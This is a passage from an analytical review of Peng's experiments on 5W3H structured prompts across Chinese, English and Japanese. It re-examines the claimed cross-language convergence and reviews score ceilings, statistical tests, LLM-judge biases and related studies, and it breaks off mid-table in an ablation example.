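Hand-written 5W3H prompts beat the one-line prompt only in Chinese. In English and Japanese they did significantly worse, and their advantage on business tasks disappeared. Raw JSON greatly widened the differences between languages, which otherwise varied little with the kind of prompt.

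*Does Structured Intent Representation Generalize?*, the paper on this experiment, also measures how much the models differ. The measure is the standard deviation of the three models' GA scores on each task, averaged over the 60 tasks.

| Prompt | Chinese | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-line | 0.655 | 0.481 | 0.459 |
| Raw JSON | 0.788 | 0.504 | 0.968 |
| Hand-written 5W3H | 0.454 | 0.496 | 0.722 |
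| AI-expanded 5W3H | 0.551 | 0.625 | 0.731 |

Hand-written 5W3H requests made the models' outputs more alike in Chinese and less alike in Japanese, and had little effect in English. The paper calls the pattern mixed. It also describes the Japanese figures for 5W3H as similar to the figure for one-line requests, although they are more than 50% higher.

Randomness may explain part of the fall in Chinese. According to the paper, the models answered the one-line prompts at a more random setting than the others, which would tend to increase the differences between outputs. Randomness can't explain the rise in Japanese, where the one-line prompts had the smallest differences despite the more random setting. The earlier paper reports the least random setting for all 540 Chinese outputs, so the two papers' accounts of the same data conflict.

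The paper's main claim is that AI expansion works as well as writing the fields by hand, because overall GA did not differ significantly in any language. But the two methods differed widely on some types of task. In Chinese, AI-expanded prompts scored 3.97 on business tasks, against 4.50 for hand-written ones, so most of the gain over one-line prompts was lost. On travel tasks they did better, 4.88 against 4.53. This may be because a language model can guess what a tourist wants more easily than who will read a particular company's report.

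### Six kinds of prompt

The six-prompt experiment switched to American models and added two prompt layouts that were already popular. One of them, CO-STAR, stands for context, objective, style, tone, audience and response format. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Assessment* used it to test models on a Turkish medical exam. In that prompt, the context field gave the model the role of an expert physician, the audience was clinicians and trainees, and the response format was a table of question numbers and answer letters.

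RISEN stands for role, instructions, steps, end goal and narrowing. In *Leveraging large language models for automated depression screening*, the role was a screening assistant and the instructions were to predict a person's answers to a depression questionnaire from an interview. The steps divided up the work, the end goal was accurate predictions, and the narrowing limited what the model should consider.

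The table shows average GA, the overall spread that Peng reports, and the standard deviation of the three models' average scores in each language.

| Prompt | Average GA | Reported spread | Between models, Chinese | Between models, English | Between models, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-line | 4.463 | 0.470 | 0.545 | 0.132 | 0.732 |
| Raw JSON | 4.141 | 0.824 | 0.164 | 0.371 | 0.406 |
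| Hand-written 5W3H | 4.683 | 0.378 | 0.251 | 0.273 | 0.042 |
| AI-expanded 5W3H | 4.930 | 0.127 | 0.019 | 0.033 | 0.205 |
| CO-STAR | 4.978 | 0.020 | 0.017 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| RISEN | 4.983 | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.010 | 0.025 |

Peng's main result is that cross-language spread fell 24-fold, from 0.470 with one-line prompts to 0.020 with CO-STAR. However, the 0.470 figure includes differences between models as well as languages, and scores close to 5 leave little room for spread.

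The figures for differences between models aren't comparable with those from the three-language experiment. Two models that fail on different tasks can have the same average, and only the earlier measure would detect that difference.

In English, hand-written 5W3H again scored lower than a one-line prompt, this time with all three models. Its overall score was 0.22 points higher, but two-thirds of that gain came from Gemini in Japanese, where the score rose from 3.70 to 5.00. The score fell in five of the nine combinations of model and language.

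Peng attributes the better results to dividing an intent into explicit fields, whichever fields a layout has. But hand-written and AI-expanded 5W3H have the same eight fields, and in English they averaged 4.25 and 4.97, so the content of the fields must have mattered a great deal. The two older layouts also differed from AI-expanded 5W3H in that an experimenter wrote them by hand and they tended to be shorter.

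Raw JSON did especially badly in English. Claude scored 3.33, GPT-4o 3.32 and Gemini 2.68, while the averages in Chinese and Japanese were above 4.6. Peng's earlier papers suggest that models sometimes treat JSON as a request to reply in JSON and are more sensitive to this mismatch in English. The English content may also have been weak. In the three-language experiment, the JSON and hand-written prompts had the same content, and in English both scored lower than one-line prompts. If the six-prompt experiment reused that content, its weakness could explain part of both results.

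JSON also had an inconsistent effect on the differences between models. Peng writes that JSON increased these differences in English and Japanese, but the published figures show an increase only in English. In Japanese, the differences fell from 0.732 to 0.406 because Claude and GPT-4o got slightly worse and Gemini improved.

Peng (2026) later wrote in *Intent Signal Theory* that 5W3H had outperformed CO-STAR and RISEN on measures sensitive to the user's specific intent. The only measure reported for the six-prompt experiment was GA, on which AI-expanded 5W3H scored slightly lower than the other two.

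### Gemini's larger gain

AI expansion helped Gemini much more than Claude. The table shows the change in GA from one-line to AI-expanded prompts.

| Model | Chinese | English | Japanese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.300 | +0.350 | 0.000 | +0.217 |
| GPT-4o | +0.350 | +0.533 | −0.350 | +0.178 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.283 | +0.517 | +1.217 | +1.006 |

Peng calls this weak-model compensation. A strong model can infer what a short prompt leaves out, while a weaker one needs the prompt to state it. "Weak" here means only that a model scored low with one-line prompts. Gemini scored about 3.7 in Chinese and Japanese but 4.45 in English, slightly above GPT-4o, and the two models' gains in English were almost the same.

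Peng acknowledges a simpler explanation, which is that Claude started at 4.78 out of 5 and could hardly improve, while Gemini started at 3.96. Peng still prefers compensation, partly because Gemini's final score nearly matched Claude's, but a ceiling at 5 would also produce this. Peng also argues that the pattern held in all three languages, but the English results contradict this.

In English, hand-written 5W3H lowered Gemini's score by 0.50 points, Claude's by 0.17 and GPT-4o's by 0.08. This is another reason to doubt that explicit fields compensate for weakness in general, because Gemini had the largest loss here despite having the largest overall gain.

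### GPT-4o's loss in Japanese

GPT-4o's score in Japanese fell from 4.95 with one-line prompts to 4.60 with AI-expanded ones. Travel guides still scored 5.00, but business tasks scored 4.45 and technical tasks 4.35. The judge noted missing figures, visual elements and sections that the prompts had requested. Claude scored 4.98 with the same prompts.

Peng attributes this to "encoding overhead", meaning that eight fields were more than GPT-4o could handle on complex tasks in Japanese. The number of fields can't be the whole reason, because hand-written 5W3H also has eight and scored 4.92. The AI-expanded prompts may have asked for more than the hand-written ones. This fits another finding by Yang and colleagues, that stating every requirement in a single prompt lowered performance because models struggled to follow so many instructions.

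If so, part of the loss may not matter to users. If the expansion tool adds a request for a chart that the user never wanted, an output without a chart still loses marks.

### Stated detail in place of guesses

Like Yang and colleagues, Peng starts from the guesses a model makes when a prompt leaves out details. Peng argues that these guesses depend on the language as well as the model, so stating the details should make outputs more alike across languages and models.

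*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) also supports the idea that missing details cause variation. Vague programming requests made models' answers 2.79 times as inconsistent as the original requests did. But on one set of vague tasks, a model's ten attempts all behaved the same way in 50–73% of cases, so a model can make the same guess every time, whether or not the guess is right.

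Peng expresses the theory in terms of entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Let $I$ be the user's intent and $P$ the prompt. The claim is that a structured prompt leaves less uncertainty about the intent:

$$H(I\mid P_{\text{structured}})<H(I\mid P_{\text{one-line}})$$

This is reasonable when the user fills in the fields. It fails for the AI-expanded prompts in the experiments, because the expansion tool saw only the one-line prompt. Unless the tool knows something else about the user, its output can't contain more information about that user's intent than the sentence it started from:

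$$H(I\mid P_{\text{AI-expanded}})\geq H(I\mid P_{\text{one-line}})$$

AI expansion could still make models' outputs more alike by giving every model the same guesses about what the user wants. Suppose a one-line request for a market report leads Claude to write for investors and Gemini to write for consumers. If the expansion tool specifies that the readers are executives, both models will write for executives, though the user may have wanted a report for engineers. Expansion could still improve the typical output, because the tool might make better guesses than a weaker model would.

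*Intent Signal Theory* partly recognises this limit. Peng separates public details, which a model can predict from its training, from private ones, which are specific to the user. If a private detail is missing from the prompt and the model has no other source for it, even a much better model can only substitute something generic. The theory also measures how much of the intent a prompt leaves out:

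$$L=1-\sum_i w_i m_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the importance of field $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if the prompt includes that field and 0 if it doesn't. The weights add up to 1. If the task has a weight of 0.4, the audience 0.4 and the length 0.2, a prompt that states only the task has a loss of 0.6. The weights could come from an experiment that removes one field at a time, as Peng later did.

The measure has the same limitation with AI expansion. Once the tool has filled in the audience and the length, every $m_i$ is 1 and the loss is zero, even if the tool chose the wrong audience.

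None of the three experiments separates the effect of the fields from the effect of the information in them. *Intent Signal Theory* states that completeness, rather than length, caused the improvement in the Chinese experiment, but that experiment tested neither a long prompt without the extra details nor an unstructured prompt with them. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) provides an example of a control of this kind, comparing prompts that required JSON or XML answers to maths problems with a prose prompt that asked for the same analysis in free text. Comparing the prose prompt with a very short one measures the effect of the added instructions, and comparing it with the JSON prompt measures the effect of the format.

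### The user studies

Peng also ran two small user studies. In one, Peng asked 20 users of the 5W3H platform how many follow-up prompts they typically needed before and after adopting it. The reported average fell from 3.33 to 1.13. These figures rely on memory, and the survey didn't include anyone who had tried the platform and stopped using it.

The answer options also exaggerated the improvement. The lowest option for follow-ups before adoption was "1–2", which Peng counted as 1.5, while the options for after adoption included 0 and 1. A user who needed one follow-up both before and after would seem to have improved by half a follow-up.

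In the other study, 50 people each chose a real task and tried it three times with the AI model they normally used, most often DeepSeek or ByteDance's Doubao. Peng asked them to rate their satisfaction from 1 to 5.

| Attempt | Prompt | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| First | One sentence | 3.16 |
| Second | AI-expanded 5W3H, unchanged | 3.66 |
| Third | AI-expanded 5W3H, edited by the user | 4.04 |

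The average number of rounds needed fell from 4.05 without 5W3H to 1.62 with it. 82% of participants said the expansion needed changes to no more than two fields.

This study has a clear advantage over the experiments because the participants knew what they wanted, so no judge had to infer it. But everyone followed the same order, so by the third attempt they had seen two answers to their own question and had time to work out what was missing. Peng calls this a fundamental limitation and says the improvement almost certainly includes some learning. Giving half the participants the 5W3H prompt first would have helped to separate the effect of the prompt from that of learning.

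*Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) compared 153 people who had help specifying a task to an AI system with a control group of 144 who had none. Both groups then did a second task without help, and the people who had been helped earlier wrote better prompts. Even so, 37% of them pasted in the wording of the task, compared with 44% of the control group. Structured help may have some lasting benefit, but many people won't write a detailed prompt unless a tool makes them.

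### Independence and age of the evidence

Peng wrote all three papers alone, created the 5W3H framework, and is the founder and chief executive of Huizhou Lateni AI Technology, the company behind lateni.com. No outside party helped design, run or analyse the six-prompt experiment. The papers disclose these connections, and Peng has published the prompts, outputs and scores for others to check.

There appears to be no independent replication. In May 2026, Peng still listed one as future work.

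Newer models have also superseded all the models tested, including the three Chinese ones. Peng ran the six-prompt experiment in March 2026 with a version of GPT-4o from August 2024 and versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 from spring 2025. The gains could be smaller today if newer models are better at inferring what users want from short prompts, though they still wouldn't have private details that users left out.

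### Related trials by other researchers

The closest independent trial, *Less Back-and-Forth* (Ghosh, 2026), is much smaller. It tested ChatGPT, Claude and Grok on four English tasks. One version of each prompt was a single short request. Another used a checklist to add a role or rules, some context and an answer format. In a third, the model asked one to three questions before answering. The table shows the average scores out of 8 and their standard deviation across the models.

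| Prompt | ChatGPT | Claude | Grok | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short request | 5.62 | 6.00 | 5.38 | 0.31 |
| Checklist | 7.88 | 7.25 | 7.38 | 0.33 |
| Clarifying questions | 7.12 | 7.38 | 5.50 | 1.02 |

The checklist raised the average by 1.83 points but did not change the gap between models. Clarifying questions widened the gap, because Grok's final answers sometimes strayed from the task. A different person handled each model, so some of these differences may come from the scorers. The checklist also added information, such as a holiday budget, so this trial can't isolate the effect of structure either.

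Other studies compare named layouts. *Enhancing Case Formulation Competence in Novice Counselors* reports that CO-STAR and two similar layouts outperformed unstructured prompts in a pilot. *Automatic extraction of SmPC document for IDMP data model construction* compared outputs from three other layouts with reference texts about medicines and found that the results differed by layout. CARE, which included an example of the desired answer, performed best with both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. This counts against the idea that any set of explicit fields works equally well, though the example also gave the models extra information.

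In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) provide the best independent evidence for larger gains in weaker models. They gave models up to 20 instructions at once, such as a word limit or a required heading, and used programs to check which ones each reply followed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then rewrote the instructions as a grouped checklist. It was told not to add or remove requirements, but it could say which of two conflicting instructions took priority.

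On prompts with 8 to 20 instructions, the rewrite raised the instruction-following rate by 11.0 percentage points for GPT-5-mini and 3.3 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4.6 itself showed no significant change. Adding extra text or just reordering the instructions barely helped the two weaker models.

With 20 instructions, the standard deviation across the three models fell from 21 points to 12, so the encoding made the models more alike without adding facts about the task. However, they converged partly because the strongest model, Claude, fell from 62.7% to 56.0%. The experiment also did not compare languages.

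Anand and Chattaraj then tested nine models from three companies and found a correlation of −0.85 between a model's original score and its gain. Because the gain is calculated by subtracting the original score, random error alone would produce some negative correlation.

Two other studies found a similar pattern. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), smaller open models gained the most from structured prompts and OpenAI's o3 Mini gained little. Gaps between models narrowed on some tests and widened on others. In *Select-then-Solve* (2026), step-by-step reasoning raised Qwen3-30B's score on a programming test from 18% to 64% but lowered GPT-5's by 15 points. Both studies changed how the models approached a problem more than how the user described a goal.

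Weaker models don't always benefit. In *Beyond Poetry* (2026), a test of writing in a classical Arabic genre, rules and examples improved the rhetoric and coherence of the two strongest models but destabilised the weaker open-weight ones.

*Ego2Act* (2026), a test of video generators, also found no benefit for the weaker model. The researchers added detailed scene descriptions to five prompts and had an automatic judge score every video against the original goal. The stronger generator, Wan-2.7, improved from 70.4 to 84.9, while Cosmos-3 stayed at 25.2, so the gap between them grew from 45 points to 60. However, the researchers had picked the five cases based on earlier results.

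## How scoring affects the measured spread

Peng claims that structured prompts cut the differences between languages 24-fold. That figure comes from nine average scores for each kind of prompt, one for each combination of three models and three languages. The scores are all public, so anyone can redo the calculation.

### Recalculating the 24-fold fall

The reported spread for one-line prompts, 0.470, is the standard deviation of all nine averages, so it combines differences between models with differences between languages. The differences between models account for about two-thirds of the variance.

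This table adds each model's own spread across the three languages. The last column averages those three figures.

| Prompt | Reported, all nine averages | Claude | GPT-4o | Gemini | Average within a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-line | 0.470 | 0.180 | 0.277 | 0.428 | 0.295 |
| Raw JSON | 0.824 | 0.906 | 0.809 | 0.983 | 0.899 |
| Hand-written 5W3H | 0.378 | 0.289 | 0.362 | 0.527 | 0.393 |
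| AI-expanded 5W3H | 0.127 | 0.010 | 0.203 | 0.042 | 0.085 |
| CO-STAR | 0.020 | 0.000 | 0.019 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| RISEN | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.019 |

The recalculation supports only part of the claim. With AI-expanded 5W3H, CO-STAR and RISEN, every model's scores varied less across languages than with one-line prompts, and for CO-STAR the spread fell by a factor of 30. For hand-written 5W3H, the reported spread is a fifth lower than for one-line prompts, but the spread within a model is a third higher. The hand-written prompts brought the three models' averages closer together, which lowered the reported figure and hid the wider gaps between languages. Dividing a request into fields therefore does not reliably make scores more alike across languages.

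The 30-fold figure is also sensitive to small changes in scoring. Each average covers 60 whole-number scores, so one lost mark lowers it by 1/60. The published averages show that the 540 outputs for CO-STAR lost 12 marks in total and those for RISEN lost 9. RISEN lost fewer marks but has twice the spread, so its spread fell only 15-fold. If three of Claude's Japanese outputs for CO-STAR had each lost one mark, CO-STAR's spread would also have fallen 15-fold.

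### How the ceiling shrinks the spread

No score can exceed 5, so a very high average leaves little room for a standard deviation. Let $d_i=5-y_i$ be the distance of average $i$ from the top of the scale, and let $\bar{d}$ be the mean of these distances over $n$ averages. Then

$$s^2=\frac{\sum_i d_i^2-n\bar{d}^2}{n-1}$$

None of the distances is negative, so the sum of their squares is at most the square of their sum, $n^2\bar{d}^2$. Substituting this gives

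$$s\leq\sqrt{n}\,(5-\bar{y})$$

The standard deviation reaches this limit when a single average accounts for all the lost marks. CO-STAR's nine averages have a mean of 4.978, so their standard deviation can't exceed 3 × 0.022, or about 0.067. With scores that high, the reported spread had to fall at least sevenfold from 0.470, wherever the lost marks were. The same calculation within each model gives an average limit of 0.038, so that spread also had to fall more than sevenfold from 0.295.

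The rest of the fall tells us little about languages. If 12 lost marks landed at random among nine averages, the standard deviation would typically be about

$$\frac{\sqrt{12/9}}{60}\approx 0.019$$

The observed spread was 0.020. Any remaining differences between languages or models were too small for this scale to detect. With one-line prompts, the outputs lost 290 marks. Random scatter would produce a spread of only about 0.1 in those scores, and the actual differences are too large to be chance.

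A maximum score can hide a difference in quality between languages. Suppose that English outputs deserve 4.8 out of 5 and Japanese outputs 4.4, and that a better prompt improves both by 0.7. Both would then score 5, although they would score 5.5 and 5.1 on a longer scale.

Whether this matters depends on what the user needs. Someone who only needs outputs that deserve a 5 may not care about differences in quality above that level. For that person, the convergence is real if the judge's scores are accurate.

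The ceiling also affects the comparison between layouts. Peng used an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is reliably smaller than a chosen margin, and concluded that AI-expanded 5W3H, CO-STAR and RISEN perform equally well to within 0.2 points. But all three averaged above 4.9 on a scale that stops at 5, so their averages could not have differed by more than 0.1.

### How much room each model had to improve

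The same caution applies to Gemini's larger gain, which Peng attributes to structured prompts compensating for a weaker model. The number of marks each model lost shows how much room it had to improve.

| Model | Marks lost, one-line | Marks lost, AI-expanded | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40 | 1 | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 62 | 30 | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 188 | 7 | 96% |

Gemini's gain was 4.6 times as large as Claude's, but Gemini had lost 4.7 times as many marks to begin with, so the two models recovered about the same share of their lost marks. GPT-4o recovered only half of its lost marks, mainly because its Japanese scores fell.

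Peng also reports that the gains differ significantly between models (p < 0.001). A ceiling would produce the same result, so the result doesn't distinguish a ceiling from compensation. Compensation may still be real, but showing it would require a scale on which Claude could also have gained a full point.

### What Levene's test compares

Peng supports the claim about languages with Levene's test, which asks whether several groups of scores are equally spread out. The test first replaces each score with its distance from the average of its own group. For output $j$ in language $l$, that distance is

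$$z_{lj}=\left|y_{lj}-\bar{y}_l\right|$$

It then tests whether the average distance differs between groups. Cross-language spread measures the differences between the languages' averages, but subtracting $\bar{y}_l$ removes those differences.

Suppose four English outputs score 2, 3, 3 and 4, and four Japanese outputs score 3, 4, 4 and 5. The Japanese average is one point higher, but the scores' distances from their language's average are 1, 0, 0 and 1 in both languages, so Levene's test would find no difference in spread.

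The reported p-values are 0.075 for one-line prompts, 0.845 for CO-STAR and 0.259 for RISEN. None is below the usual threshold of 0.05, not even the one for one-line prompts, which are supposed to show the problem. Each test also covers only one kind of prompt, so the results don't show whether the spread changed from one kind to another.

A better test would resample the 60 tasks many times, recalculate each model's cross-language spread under both prompts, and count how often the difference changes sign. This test would need only the published scores, but it would not remove the ceiling.

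### Instructions that a short prompt does not contain

Besides goal alignment, the experiment in *Does Structured Intent Representation Generalize?* used a composite score, the average of five ratings from the judge: task completion, structure, specificity, adherence to constraints and overall quality. One-line prompts contained no explicit constraints, so their outputs could get full marks for adherence by default, which the paper calls a "free pass". Giving every model the same full marks also makes the models look more alike.

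The choice of score can reverse the result. This table shows the average spread between models for each task and score, calculated from the same outputs.

| Language | Composite, one-line | Composite, hand-written | GA, one-line | GA, hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.160 | 0.452 | 0.655 | 0.454 |
| English | 0.778 | 0.806 | 0.481 | 0.496 |
| Japanese | 0.290 | 0.802 | 0.459 | 0.722 |

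In Chinese, hand-written 5W3H requests nearly triple the differences between models on the composite score but reduce them by about 30% on the goal alignment score. In Japanese, they increase the differences on both scores.

The free pass on adherence can't explain the whole gap in English composite scores. The composite averages five ratings from 1 to 5, so adherence alone can shift it by at most 0.8 points. In Chinese, hand-written prompts scored 0.31 points lower than one-line prompts, which adherence could fully explain. In English they scored 1.23 points lower, so at least 0.43 points must have come from the other ratings.

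The scores for English travel guides are even harder to explain by an inflated composite. With one-line prompts, the guides averaged 4.98 for goal alignment but only 3.29 on the composite. The paper cites this gap as a sign of inflation, even though the composite is the lower score.

Peng dropped the composite from the six-prompt experiment because of this bias. Goal alignment has a similar problem, because a long prompt lets the judge check an output item by item, while with a short one it has to infer what was wanted. The extra detail could raise the score of an output that covers every item and lower the score of one that misses a few. Which effect is larger probably depends on how well the model follows long instructions, so the scoring itself can create differences between models.

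### What the judge saw

How much the asymmetry matters in the six-prompt experiment depends on whether the judge saw the full prompt, and the paper is inconsistent about this. Peng writes in the method description that the judge received the original task description and the first 8,000 characters of the output. But Peng also attributes GPT-4o's low Japanese scores to the judge detecting that items requested in the prompt were missing, and lists as a limitation that the judge may have had a fuller specification for structured prompts.

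If the judge saw only the one-sentence task, it scored every output by the same standard, but that standard depended on its guess about the user. An output could then score 5 even if it didn't suit the audience stated in the full prompt. If the judge saw the full prompt, the standard changed with the prompt, so a 4.5 for a one-line prompt doesn't mean the same as a 4.5 for a detailed one.

The 8,000-character limit may also have affected the languages differently. It covers roughly 1,300 words of English, while 8,000 Chinese characters hold several times as much content. The tasks typically called for 500 to 3,000 words, so the judge could have read a long Chinese report in full but only the first half of its English equivalent, and marked the English one down as unfinished. The cutoff can't have been a large problem for every long output, because AI-expanded prompts averaged 4.97 in English.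 It might have contributed to the lower English scores for hand-written 5W3H. The published outputs would show how many exceeded the limit.

Judges also become less reliable when a request is vague. In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) had six LLM judges assess plans for completing office tasks with software tools. The researchers made each request more ambiguous without changing the correct plan, and compared the judges' marks with those of a program that had the correct plan.

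As the requests became more ambiguous, the judges' agreement with the program fell 1.5 times as fast when they couldn't see the correct plan. On the most ambiguous requests, all six judges had 77–82% agreement with the program, regardless of their size. A stronger judge may therefore help little with one-line prompts, although these results come from plans made of tool calls, which are very different from travel guides.

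Showing the judge a correct answer sometimes lowered agreement, by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Verma and colleagues suggest that these judges relied too heavily on matching the reference. Detailed marking criteria raised agreement by up to 6.5 points for one pairing of judge and model. For another pairing, the gain was smaller, and agreement fell on the most ambiguous requests.

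### The same answer in different languages

A judge may also be more generous in some languages than in others. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, using requests and answers professionally translated from English into 22 languages. The content was the same in every language, so any consistent difference in scores had to come from the judge or the translation.

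Four LLM judges rated about 400 answers per language on a scale of 1 to 5. Hindi had the highest average across the judges (3.71) and Italian the lowest (3.20). Languages with less text on the web tended to score higher. The next table gives each judge's average for the three languages in Peng's experiments, calculated from the published scores.

| Judge | Chinese | English | Japanese | Standard deviation |
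|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 32B | 4.07 | 3.84 | 4.00 | 0.12 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 3.14 | 2.97 | 3.39 | 0.21 |
| M-Prometheus 14B | 2.67 | 2.92 | 2.80 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.46 | 3.28 | 3.64 | 0.18 |

Claude's cross-language spread with one-line prompts was 0.18, and some of these judges would produce a spread that large even if the answers didn't differ. Qwen and Llama also rated Japanese highest and English lowest, the same order as Claude's and GPT-4o's scores for one-line prompts. Judge bias is only a possible explanation, though, because Gemini's scores didn't follow that order and the study didn't include DeepSeek-V3, which judged Peng's outputs.

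A bias of this kind would also disappear when scores reach the top of the scale. The researchers deliberately scored the worse answer from each pair, because better answers would have bunched near the top. If a judge is lenient in Japanese, this adds to the spread when outputs deserve a 4 but not when they all get a 5. Some of the fall in Peng's figures could therefore have occurred because the judge's bias no longer affected the scores.

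Newer judges have the same problem. The gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring languages was 0.55–0.63 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.71–1.28 for Qwen3-32B with reasoning on. Japanese was among the three languages GPT-4.1-mini scored most strictly, the opposite of what Qwen 2.5 and Llama did, so a correction for one judge may not suit another.

The usual check on a judge is whether it scores the better of two answers higher, which can't detect the bias. If a judge adds half a point to everything in Hindi, the better Hindi answer still scores higher. Zhou and colleagues also tested reward models, which are trained to give numerical scores. Some chose the better answer more than 90% of the time, yet with the same pass mark for every language, the share of answers that passed differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages.

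Using a separate pass mark for each language reduced these gaps by 61% on average. The rest remained partly because the bias varies from answer to answer, so subtracting one number per language can't remove it.

Differences in how predictable the text is may partly explain why reward models score languages differently. The models gave higher scores in languages where the text was less predictable to them, but language still affected the scores after the researchers controlled for predictability.

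Other studies have found the opposite. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites several earlier studies in which judges gave lower scores to answers in languages with less training text. The findings may conflict because the answers differed in quality. A judge that reads a language poorly might score a bad answer too high because it misses the faults, or a good answer too low because it misses the strengths.

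Judges can also favour one language when they compare an English answer directly with one in another language. *Fairness or Fluency?* gave seven judges pairs of exam answers, one right and one wrong, in different languages. When the question was in English, most judges leaned towards the English answer whether or not it was right. When the question was in the other language, Aya Expanse still nearly always leaned towards English, while M-Prometheus nearly always leaned towards the language of the question.

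### Rewording the judge's instructions

A judge also works from a prompt, and the wording of that prompt can change its verdicts. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, gave 25 judges the same items under two differently worded instructions and repeated each instruction unchanged. The researchers measured how much agreement rewording cost beyond a judge's ordinary variation:

$$\Delta=\text{agreement between wordings}-\text{agreement between repeats}$$

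The analysis excluded results where a judge agreed with itself less than 90% of the time, because that judge's agreement had little room to fall further.

| Task | Possible answers | Average $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Rate how well a summary holds together | 1 to 5 | −18.1 points |
| Decide whether a statement is accurate | Yes or no | −5.7 |
| Choose the better response | A or B | −4.5 |
| Choose the more relevant passage | A or B | −3.4 |

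Goal alignment is also rated on a scale from 1 to 5, the least stable kind here. Much of the instability comes from the number of options. When the researchers merged ratings of 4 and 5 into "high" and the rest into "low", the loss shrank from 18.1 points to 7.4. Most changes on the full scale were also only one step.

The DeepSeek results are the most relevant to Peng's experiments. DeepSeek-V4 judges gave a summary the same rating twice only 63–74% of the time, even at the least random setting. If DeepSeek-V3 changed a third of its scores by one point at random, the changes would mostly cancel out, and the average over 60 outputs would typically move by about 0.07. That is small compared with a spread of 0.295.

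The effect of a stricter instruction wouldn't cancel out. If the judge reserved a 5 for exceptional work, many CO-STAR and RISEN outputs would score below 5, and differences between languages might reappear in the scores. The 24-fold fall could then shrink without any change in the outputs. Rescoring Peng's published outputs with stricter instructions would show whether it does.

Rewording the judge's prompt can also change which of two answers wins. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict for that pair. In a smaller test with 10 of the questions, switching to an equivalent prompt changed the majority verdict in a quarter of cases.

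These figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary comparisons. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality, and the judges' scores for them were often nearly equal. The order of the answers also varied randomly between trials, so some reversals may reflect a preference for whichever answer came first.

### Adding more judges

Peng suggests scoring by several judges as a possible improvement. How much this helps depends on whether the judges make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, including DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people.

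If the errors of $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar{\phi}$, the panel is worth about as much as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding judges with similar errors could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. On 51 of the 1,000 items all nine were wrong together, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%.

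Choosing judges from different companies did not solve this. The three most strongly correlated pairs each combined judges from different families: Claude with Gemini, GPT-4o with Claude, and Mistral with DeepSeek. Peng chose DeepSeek-V3 for the six-prompt experiment because it was unrelated to the models under test. This prevented the judge from marking its own work, which had happened in the earlier experiments, but it may still make the same wrong guesses about a one-line prompt as the models it marks.

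Many items in Kohli's main test were ambiguous even to people, which may have made the judges' errors more alike. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. On a different task, choosing the better of two responses, they were equivalent to 2.0.

*SynthAVE* (2026), which used LLM judges to check product labels for online shops, found a similar pattern. Its 21 combinations of models and prompts were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. Errors correlated at 0.53 on average within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding another prompt within the same family. Unlike Kohli's panel, this panel did better than each of its members.

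A panel of judges is least useful against a bias its members share. Three of the four judges in the table of Chinese, English and Japanese scores rated English lowest. Even with all four judges' scores averaged, the same answers score 0.2 points higher in Japanese than in English.

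## Scoring outputs against an intent written in advance

Some researchers write down the result they want first, then change the prompt and check every output against that record. They can remove a detail from the prompt to measure how much worse the outputs match without it, or keep every detail and change only the wording, language or timing to measure how well the outputs match the same intent.

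### Removing one field at a time

In May 2026 Peng ran an ablation study, removing parts of a prompt one at a time to see what each contributed. Peng prepared complete 5W3H prompts for 30 tasks, 10 each in travel planning, business analysis and technical documentation. Each task had eight versions: the complete prompt and seven that each lacked one field. Every version kept the "what" field because it identified the task.

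Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in Chinese, English and Japanese. DeepSeek-V3, Qwen-Max and Kimi answered only in Chinese. This produced 2,880 outputs: 1,440 in Chinese, 720 in English and 720 in Japanese.

DeepSeek-V3 judged them all. It first gave each output a GA score without knowing which field was missing. It then gave every field two marks of 0, 0.5 or 1, one for whether the output addressed the field at all ($r_i$) and one for whether the content matched the complete prompt ($f_i$). With weights $w_i$ that add up to 1, the structural score $S$ and the fidelity score $F$ are

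$$S=\sum_i w_i r_i\qquad\qquad F=\sum_i w_i f_i$$

Suppose a user wants a competitor analysis for enterprise clients who are choosing a supplier, but the model writes one for consumers. That analysis only partly serves the user's purpose. The weights here are invented.

| Field | Weight | Addressed | Right content | Contribution to $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Who | 0.20 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
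| Why | 0.15 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.075 |
| How to do | 0.15 | 1 | 1 | 0.15 |
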